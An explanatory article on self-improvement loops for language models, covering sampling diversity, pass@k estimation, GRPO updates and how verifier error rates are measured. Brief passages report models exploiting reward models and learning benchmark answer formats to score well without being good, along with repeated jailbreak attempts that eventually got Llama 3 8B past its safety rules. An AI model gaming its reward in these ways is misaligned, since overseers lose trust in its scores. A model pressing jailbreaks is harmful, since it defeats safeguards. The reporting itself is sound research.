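# How Sample Diversity and Verifier Accuracy Limit Self-Improvement in Language Models

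## How a generate-verify-train loop works

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it gains most of its ability by imitating text that people wrote. Good worked solutions in mathematics and programming are scarce and slow to write, so a generate-verify-train loop trains the model on its own answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, a verifier checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Each pass through these steps is called a round, and most loops run many rounds.

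The basic loop uses no worked solutions from outside, so any improvement has to come from picking out the better answers among those the model can already produce. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for a round to make progress. Some of the sampled answers have to be good, particularly on problems where the model's most likely answer is bad, and the verifier's scores have to reliably separate the good answers from the rest.

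### Sampling eight answers

Suppose a small model is asked for 17 × 24 and gives the correct answer, 408, about a quarter of the time. At each step, the model scores every token it could write next, then picks one at random. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) gives the standard rule, in which the chance of picking a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If two digits are in contention and the correct one scores one point higher, the model writes the correct digit 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1, and 62% at 2.

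As the temperature approaches zero, the model always writes the top-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and eight greedy answers to 17 × 24 would be identical. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a loop can gain nothing from identical answers because there is nothing to choose between. Too high a temperature can also be a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, reports sampling at temperature 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and at 0.7 in the second, where higher settings produced incoherent text.

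Suppose two of the eight samples reach 408, one by adding 340 and 68 and the other by adding 240 and 168. Three add 340 and 68 but drop the carry and get 308. Two miscalculate 17 × 4 as 48 and get 388, and one miscalculates it as 58 and gets 398. Sample diversity covers these differences in both correctness and method.

### Marking them

The simplest verifier for this problem is an answer key. A short program extracts the final number and compares it with 408, so it accepts two answers and rejects six. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over problems. For this problem, the estimate from these eight samples is 25%. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. This problem counts as covered at k = 8. A model with a true 25% chance of getting each answer right would cover it with eight samples about 90%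 of the time.

A right answer that the verifier accepts is a true positive, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. The answer key made no errors on these eight, but it could on others. It might reject "four hundred and eight" because it looks for digits, and it would accept an answer in which two mistakes happened to cancel. Singh and colleagues found that solutions with the right number but wrong reasoning became much more common when they showed a model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

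Other tasks need other verifiers. A compiler and unit tests can check code, and a proof checker can check formal mathematics. When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model, which gives a score instead of pass or fail. Some reward models score only the finished answer, while others score every step. Zeng and colleagues used the second kind and took the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Another language model can also check the answers, or the model that wrote them can check its own. Song and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including asking the model for a score from 1 to 10 with reasons and running a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

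Researchers use the word "verifier" in different ways. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve it for checkers with some guarantee of soundness and call trained or prompted checkers "judges". Song and colleagues also use "verifier" for a language model. The wider sense is more convenient for following a loop, because all of these checkers have the same role in it.

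### Training on the marks

Rejection fine-tuning is the simpler of the two common updates. It discards the six wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the two right ones, weighting them equally. This raises the probability of each token in the right answers, which indirectly lowers the probability of the wrong ones somewhat.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses all eight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the calculation for right-or-wrong marks is short:

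1. Write 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean of the group is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. Subtract the mean from each mark, which leaves +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the marks, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The results are +1.73 and −0.58.

The final figure is the answer's advantage. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of every token in the answer, and if it is negative, training lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

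| Answer | Samples | Mark | Weight in rejection fine-tuning | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 2 | right | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 308 | 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 388 | 2 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 398 | 1 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

Small differences between implementations change these numbers. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root, as statisticians do for a sample, would change +1.73 to +1.62.

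The division in the third step changes how much each problem contributes to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong marks, the update from one group equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average direction of the right answers and the average direction of the wrong ones. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.433. An even split would give 0.5, the maximum, and a single right answer in eight would give 0.331. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, which squares this multiplier and so shrinks the update most for groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that skipping the division gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the valuable ones.

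When right answers are rare, the overall update is smaller, but each right answer gets a larger advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives this advantage as the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, so a single right answer among eight gets √7, or about 2.65. If that answer was right by luck, for example because two errors cancelled out, training reinforces it more strongly than it would reinforce either of two soundly reasoned answers in a group of eight.

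*DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO, which also learns from failures, outperformed rejection fine-tuning on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. This doesn't show that learning from failures caused the improvement, because GRPO used scores from a reward model while rejection fine-tuning used a check of the final answer, so the methods differed in their verifiers as well as their updates. The paper's comparison of two versions of rejection fine-tuning is easier to interpret. Training on fresh samples from the current model clearly outperformed training on samples from the starting model, and the advantage appeared late in training, once the two models differed more.

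Whichever update method a developer chooses, it has to train the model to produce answers as good as the accepted ones. Song and colleagues treat this as a further condition and say capable models usually meet it. They also warn that a model can score higher after training just because it has learned the answer format a benchmark expects.

### When a round yields nothing

Suppose instead that all eight answers to 17 × 24 are wrong. Rejection fine-tuning then has no correct answers to train on. In GRPO, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If all eight answers are right, the GRPO advantages are again zero. Rejection fine-tuning still trains on the eight answers, but because the verifier has removed none of them, the model is only learning from an ordinary sample of its own output.

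Often a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, which gives GRPO no signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is 10% for the model in the example and 66% for a problem the model solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with records of how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would give GRPO no signal with eight answers per problem, and 17% would still give none with 64. These figures are for a fixed model. In their simulated training run, the share of problems with no signal rose over time because the model came to solve more of them every time.

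One remedy, part of a method called DAPO, is to discard the uniform groups and sample replacements. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes setting the advantage to +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. An all-wrong group then produces an update, and the paper proves that on average this update raises the chance of getting at least one right answer in a group. Failed answers can therefore provide a training signal, but GRPO removes it from all-wrong groups by subtracting the mean reward. Even without that subtraction, making eight wrong answers less likely gives the model very little information about the right one.

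A round is also wasted if the verifier's marks do not track correctness. Suppose the verifier flips a coin for each answer and accepts one of the two right answers and three of the six wrong ones. The accepted pool is one-quarter right, exactly like the original sample, so imitating it should leave accuracy unchanged. GRPO converts the four marks of 1 and four marks of 0 into advantages of +1 and −1. It then raises the probability of one right answer and three wrong ones, and lowers the probability of the other four. These advantages are as large as in any evenly split group, so the run would look healthy judging by the size of the updates. Only a comparison with gold labels, which are marks taken as correct, would reveal the problem.

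Marks can also be worse than random. Without an answer key, a verifier might accept the most common answer in the group, which is 308 in the example. GRPO would then give the three answers with the dropped carry an advantage of +1.29 and the two correct answers −0.77, so the round would reinforce the mistake.

### From STaR to verifiable rewards

Training a system to imitate its own best attempts predates today's language models. In expert iteration, a 2017 method, a fast learner imitated the moves that a slower search procedure found. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was inspired by this method and applied it to written reasoning. For each problem, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote one greedy answer with its reasoning. STaR kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. In a test on adding numbers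 with up to five digits, GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit additions. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues used only one answer per problem, so a failed problem contributed no training data, and the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. To get past this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning towards that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. Singh and colleagues later had trouble with this technique.

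In 2023, most work replaced the single greedy answer with many answers sampled at a nonzero temperature. One method did this for a single round and gave rejection fine-tuning its name. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) optimized for human preferences rather than correct answers. ReST trained several times on each batch of samples, raising the score an answer needed each time. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for mathematics and code by marking answers pass or fail and restarting from the base model in every round. Their models improved more when trained on their own accepted solutions than on solutions written by people, though the improvement faded after a couple of rounds.

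Reinforcement learning made the rounds much shorter, so that the model was always learning from recent samples. The standard algorithm, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO saved memory by replacing that network's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same question, but *DeepSeekMath* still used a reward model to score the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept PPO but used a program to check answers, giving a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the program's rewards made the results noisier.

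*DeepSeek-R1* then combined GRPO with scores from fixed rules, on a far larger scale. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during training, producing answers that scored well without being good. It generated answers in batches of 8,192, with 16 answers per question, and trained for 10,400 steps. At about 16 steps per batch, that comes to about 650 rounds, compared with 16 in the arithmetic experiment of *STaR*. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

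### What counts as self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for all of these loops and for much else. Chen and colleagues define it as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". That definition also covers a chatbot that revises a draft and an agent that rewrites its own code. The loops discussed here are narrower, because they change the model's weights by training it on its own graded answers.

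Even within that group, "self" can mean different things. In *STaR* and *DeepSeek-R1*, the model generates the answers, but an answer key or test suite prepared by someone else determines which are right. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023) used no answer key and trained the model on its most common answers. A 540-billion-parameter model improved from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, plausibly because the most common answer from a model that starts at 74% is usually right, unlike that of the small model that kept writing 308. In the loops that Song and colleagues study, the model marks its own answers. They show that weighting the answers by these marks is guaranteed to improve on the original sample if, on every problem, an answer's weight rises with its correctness. An external answer key meets this condition, but a model marking its own work must recognise right answers more reliably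 than chance to meet it.

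## Measuring what the sampled answers contain

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties of a set of samples: coverage (whether any answer to a problem is right), variation in correctness (whether the same problem gets both right and wrong answers), and variety of method (whether the right answers use different methods). Samples can be high in one and low in another, as in the table's four possible groups of eight answers to 17 × 24. The last column gives the entropy of the final answers, which rises as the samples spread more evenly over more numbers.

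| Eight answers to 17 × 24 | Any right? | Variance of the marks | Methods among right answers | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right by different methods, six wrong (the earlier example) | yes | 0.19 | 2 | 1.91 |
| All right, by four methods | yes | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Four right by one method, four answering 308 | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Eight different wrong numbers | no | 0 | none | 3.00 |

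The group with four methods gives GRPO no signal. The group split between 408 and 308 gives the largest possible update but contains only one method. The group with the most varied answers contains no correct answer.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the variance of the marks is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, use this variance to estimate how much a model could still learn from a task, and they train most often on the tasks where it is highest. The variance can differ greatly between models with the same pass@1. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, imagine a model A that is right half the time on every problem and a model B that is always right on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight samples per problem, A covers 99.6%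 of the problems, and nearly every group of samples gives GRPO a signal. B covers 50% of the problems, and none of its groups give GRPO a signal.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers to each problem and count the problems with a right one, but this gives a noisy result. The standard estimator, which dates from a 2021 paper on programming problems, uses a larger number of samples, n. If c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

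pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no right answer. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every set contains a right one and the estimate is 1. Averaging over problems gives the figure for the whole test.

In the earlier example, n = 8 and c = 2. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight answers, and 15 of them use only the six wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value. Putting the observed 25% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 68%. That formula's estimates are too low on average, because the effects of overestimating and underestimating p do not cancel out when 1 − p is raised to a power.

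An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives its variance as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^2n at k = n. For a problem with a true success rate of 25% and eight samples, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points for pass@1 and 30 for pass@8. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1. Drawing 64 samples would reduce the standard deviation of pass@8 to about 6 points.

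### How coverage grows with more samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of coverage. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers per problem on tasks in mathematics, programming and formal proof, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real reported software bugs. Coverage rose on all five tasks as the number of answers grew, often by a large factor.

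| Task | Model | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |

These figures are based on the assumption that something can recognise a right answer. On the word problems, the selection methods Brown and colleagues tried stopped improving at about 100 samples.

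They also fitted a formula to the curves, coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b chosen separately for each model and task. It fitted most curves well but some poorly, especially those for formal proofs. Within a family of models, the curves had about the same shape when the number of samples was plotted on a logarithmic scale, and differed mainly in their horizontal position. Raising coverage from, say, 20% to 40% therefore took about the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one.

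Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later explained this regularity in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For a problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. This shrinks exponentially, but the fitted formula implies a much slower decline. They traced the difference to the hardest problems. If a model solved every problem 25% of the time, the share still unsolved after 99 attempts would be below one in a trillion. If its success rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share would be 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts, because some problems would have success rates very close to zero. They proved that the unsolved share follows a power law, k^−b, when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions no other distribution produces one. *A Simple Model of Inference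 Scaling Laws* (2024) had already reproduced measured curves by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

The exponent therefore depends on the choice of test problems as well as on the model, and some tests produce no power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that if very few problems have success rates near zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues found this faster decline in attempts to get Llama 3 8B to break its safety rules. Every prompt they tested eventually worked, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the decline.

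Extrapolating from a small number of samples is risky for the same reason. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of fitting a straight line to coverage on logarithmic axes, because the points all come from the same samples, they are not equally precise, and the early ones may follow a different trend from the later ones. Some of the fitted lines predicted coverage above 100%. Fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each problem gave more accurate predictions, though it can still be wrong if real success rates do not follow a beta distribution.

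Coverage can also level off early. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but the gain from doubling the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them. Epoch AI guessed that coverage would stop below 50%, but noted that very slow growth would produce similar results.

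### Lucky guesses

An answer key accepts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is flawed. If such answers are rare, they have little effect on pass@1 but much more on coverage at large k, where one lucky answer in a thousand is enough to count the problem as solved.

Dragoi and colleagues showed this with a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered every problem. A program picking at random from the 30 values would cover 97% with only 100 samples. A larger range of answers makes random picking less effective, but it can still cover many problems with enough samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random picking would cover about 3% of problems with 32 samples and 64% with 1,024.

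Guessing may explain part of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. None of the Pythia models, including the larger ones, solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, and a program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess than a short number. The models may also have failed on CodeContests because they saw little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

Manual checks suggest that less of a stronger model's coverage comes from guessing. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90%. Among answers to problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 12 were sound, excluding one problem whose answer key was wrong. On that problem, the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes gave the key's wrong answer and was marked correct. The 70-billion-parameter model never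 gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the larger model's coverage fell short of 100%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran a stricter check on the AIME. They asked a model to answer without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of 30. Among the hardest problems that the base model still solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

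Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting what they measure. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. On a harder version of the probability problems, the untrained model looked strong when τ was below 1%, but its score dropped sharply when τ rose to 2.5%.

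They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, the weights are equal. At k = 8, half the weight falls on thresholds below 8.3%, and at k = 128, half falls below 0.54%. A high pass@128 can therefore mean the model solves many problems about once in 200 attempts. Requiring a minimum success rate removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes rare sound solutions, which a self-improvement loop most needs on hard problems.

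### When two curves cross

Suppose model B from the earlier comparison improves, so that it always solves 60% of problems and never solves the other 40%. Model A still solves every problem half the time. B now leads on pass@1 by 60% to 50%, but A leads on pass@2 by 75% to 60%. The pass@k curves cross because B is more reliable on the problems it can solve, while A can solve a larger share of all the problems. Yue and colleagues drew attention to this pattern by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

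Where two pass@k curves cross matters because a loop that draws 16 answers per problem gets most of its right answers from problems that the model solves at least a few percent of the time. If the curves cross at k = 500, the model with the lower pass@k beyond that point may still supply more right answers in the next round. Beyond the crossing, the curves show what a larger sampling budget might reach, if the extra successes are not guesses.

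Whether the pass@k curves cross, and at what k, also depends on the test. *INFUSER* compares a model before and after training with its method. On four mathematics tests, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 128, but on a test of general reasoning the curves crossed at k = 4. Reporting only one value of k would have missed this difference. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends drawing 256 samples and reporting pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Small gaps at the largest k need caution, since the estimator is often noisiest there. On a test of 30 problems, a single correct sample for a previously unsolved problem raises pass@256 by 3.3 percentage points.

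### Measuring variety among the answers

Pass@k treats a problem with one right answer in 32 samples the same as a problem with 20. Zeng and colleagues therefore also track Pass@K-S, the share of problems with at least S distinct right answers among K samples. The earlier group of eight passes for S = 2 and fails for S = 3. The result depends on what counts as distinct. If any difference in the text is enough, two wordings of one solution count as two answers, and Pass@K-S mostly reflects how often the model is right.

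As a second measure, Zeng and colleagues divide the number of different equations in the correct solutions by the total number of equations in them. If the two correct solutions to 17 × 24, which use different methods, each contain two multiplications and an addition, all six equations are different and the score is 100%. If both solutions used the same method and equations, the score would be 50%. The measure can miss a change of method that uses the same equations, and it can count a rearranged equation as a new one.

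Answer entropy is the sum of −q·log₂ q over the distinct final answers, where q is the share of samples that give each answer. It is calculated without an answer key, so it does not distinguish useful variety from error. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) points out that on GSM8K, where each problem has one right answer, a wide range of final answers means that some are wrong. Token entropy, a related measure, averages the model's uncertainty about each next token. It can be high even when the model always chooses the same solution, because the model may be uncertain about how to phrase it.

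Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Jiang and colleagues measure how far each answer lies from the centre of its group and divide by the difference between the largest and smallest distances. This works for comparing answers within a group, but not for comparing groups. If every answer lies almost equally far from the centre, the divisor is close to zero and the scores become very large, however similar the answers are. The average distance between pairs of answers is better for tracking diversity over time.

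Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested such measures against human judgement. Annotators judged whether the two solutions in each of 80 pairs, all correct, used the same approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. Measures of wording and embedding distance often did not match their judgements, because solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach. Small changes in wording or notation could also push two versions of one solution further apart than two solutions with different approaches.

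Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach. The model matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. With these labels they tested five measures, including distinct equations. All five usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

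Coverage and variety of method can move in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. One version of a training method that also rewarded varied wording and equations raised pass@32 to 65.9% but cut the number of approaches to 1.52.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found a similar gap in a model trained to propose technical improvements to software systems. The model's proposals became less varied during training, but token entropy and measures of wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures based on the type of method changed by 18–29%.

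Sorting solutions by approach with a language model is therefore the best of these options for tracking methods, though it costs more, needs checking against human labels, and requires enough correct answers to sort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared solutions from four models with solutions people had posted on a mathematics forum. All four models usually got the right answer but produced fewer valid strategies than the human collection contained. Repeated sampling on 20 of the problems found more strategies, but the gains shrank each time and the models still had fewer than the human collection.

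### Choosing the samples, the temperature and the breakdown

The most useful k for someone running a self-improvement loop is the number of answers the loop draws per problem. Drawing several times that many samples to measure pass@k keeps the estimate reasonably precise. If the loop draws 8 answers per problem, 64 samples per problem is a sensible choice. Estimating pass@256 requires at least 256 samples per problem.

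A model may be able to solve a problem even if none of its sampled answers is correct. After n failures, a success rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible at the 95% level. For example, the 132 failed attempts at each of Epoch AI's ten problems are compatible with a success rate of about 2% on any one of them.

When the total number of samples is limited, it makes sense to draw more of them for hard problems. Kazdan and colleagues give the next sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Their formula for the ideal allocation assumes that the success rates are already known. It gives the most samples to problems with a success rate of 1/(2k), which for pass@100 is one success in 200 attempts. The standard estimator assumes that the number of samples per problem, n, was fixed in advance, so adaptive sampling needs the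 fitted beta distribution instead.

The best sampling temperature varies by task and model. Brown and colleagues used 0.5 for formal proofs and 0.6 for mathematics and competitive programming. For SWE-bench Lite, they tried four settings between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 problems and chose 1.6. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model changed little. A comparison at one temperature can therefore favour one of the models. A small trial on separate problems can find a good temperature for each model. The trial should measure pass@k at the k the loop will use, because the temperature that gives the best single answer may produce too little variety. Measurements that describe a running loop should use the loop's temperature.

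Finally, averages should come with a breakdown by difficulty. In Brown and colleagues' test on 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 problems more than 75% of the time and only 5 less than 10% of the time. More samples can add very little coverage on the 84, so almost any gain at large k must come from a few problems. A histogram of success rates, with problems at exactly zero shown separately, shows this. Comparisons between rounds should use difficulty groups based on a separate set of samples drawn before training. Otherwise, problems that looked hard through bad luck will seem to improve even if the model hasn't.

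## Measuring how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong

A developer can rarely tell from a loop's own records how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that observations during training are generally not enough to detect these errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To find them, the developer has to run the verifier on a labelled test set (a collection of the model's answers with gold labels) and count its mistakes.

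### Building the test set

The answers should come from the current model, because a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. The gold labels need a more reliable source than the verifier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and generated two answers to each. GPT-4o labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and two people checked 1,000 of the labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

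In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled only the answers that their verifier had rejected. They counted a rejected answer as right if two language models both judged it correct, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. This method finds wrongly rejected answers with little effort, but it can't find wrongly accepted ones.

When right answers are scarce, a random sample may contain too few to measure how the verifier treats them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, generated 64 answers per problem and kept eight, four right and four wrong where possible. A balanced set is good for measuring how often the verifier accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. But it gives a misleading estimate of the share of accepted answers that are right in a self-improvement loop, where right and wrong answers are seldom equally common.

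The developer also has to decide whether "right" describes only the final answer or the reasoning too. An answer key labels only the final answer, which may be weak evidence about the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with rewards only for the final answer. On 18 of them, cutting the trained model's reasoning short hardly changed its answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a checker that used only outcomes was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. A loop meant to teach sound reasoning therefore needs gold labels for the reasoning as well as the answer.

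### TPR, FPR and precision

Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, of which 250 are right. The verifier accepts 225 of the right answers and 75 of the 750 wrong ones.

- The true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers it accepts, is 225/250 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 75/750 = 10%.
- Youden's index (J) is TPR minus FPR, or 0.8. A perfect verifier scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.
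- Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 225/300 = 75%.

Papers often call the TPR "recall". They may also report the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR, or the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR.

Precision depends on the model as well as the verifier. If a share p of the model's answers are right,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose the same verifier marks 1,000 answers to harder problems, and only 20 are right. Its TPR, FPR and J haven't changed, so it accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 116 accepted answers are right, so rejection fine-tuning would train the model mostly on mistakes.

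| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

When the verifier accepts an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. Starting odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. Reaching 90% precision on the harder problems would require a ratio of 441, or an FPR of about 0.2% at a TPR of 90%.

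J alone doesn't show whether a verifier is good enough for hard problems. A verifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of zero also has a J of 0.8, but its precision is 100% however rare right answers are. Ordinary accuracy is an even worse guide. On the harder set, the verifier in the example marks 90% of answers correctly, while one that rejected everything would mark 98% correctly despite having a J of zero.

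It takes many wrong answers to show that a verifier's FPR is very low. By the 3/n rule, a verifier that accepts none of 1,500 independent wrong answers could still have an FPR of about 0.2%. Answers to the same problem provide less evidence because the verifier tends to make the same mistake on them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one problem, as cited in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). With that correlation, eight answers provide about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Labeling a few answers to each of many problems therefore gives better estimates of TPR and FPR than labeling many answers to each of a few problems.

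### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A reward model gives scores, so the developer has to choose a threshold for accepting answers. Suppose a reward model gives the two right answers to 17 × 24 scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the six wrong ones 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.85 accepts only the right answer that scored 0.9, for a TPR of 50%, an FPR of zero and a J of 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 accepts both right answers and one wrong one, which raises J to 0.83 but lowers precision from 100% to 67%.

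The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. A pass/fail verifier gives only one point. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example, the right answer scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the area is 0.92.

The area under the ROC curve averages over all thresholds, including many that no self-improvement loop would use. When right answers are rare, only the far left of the curve matters, where the false positive rate is close to zero. Two reward models with the same area can differ greatly there. The far left is also the hardest part to measure, because it depends on the few wrong answers with the highest scores.

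### Testing the ranking within each problem

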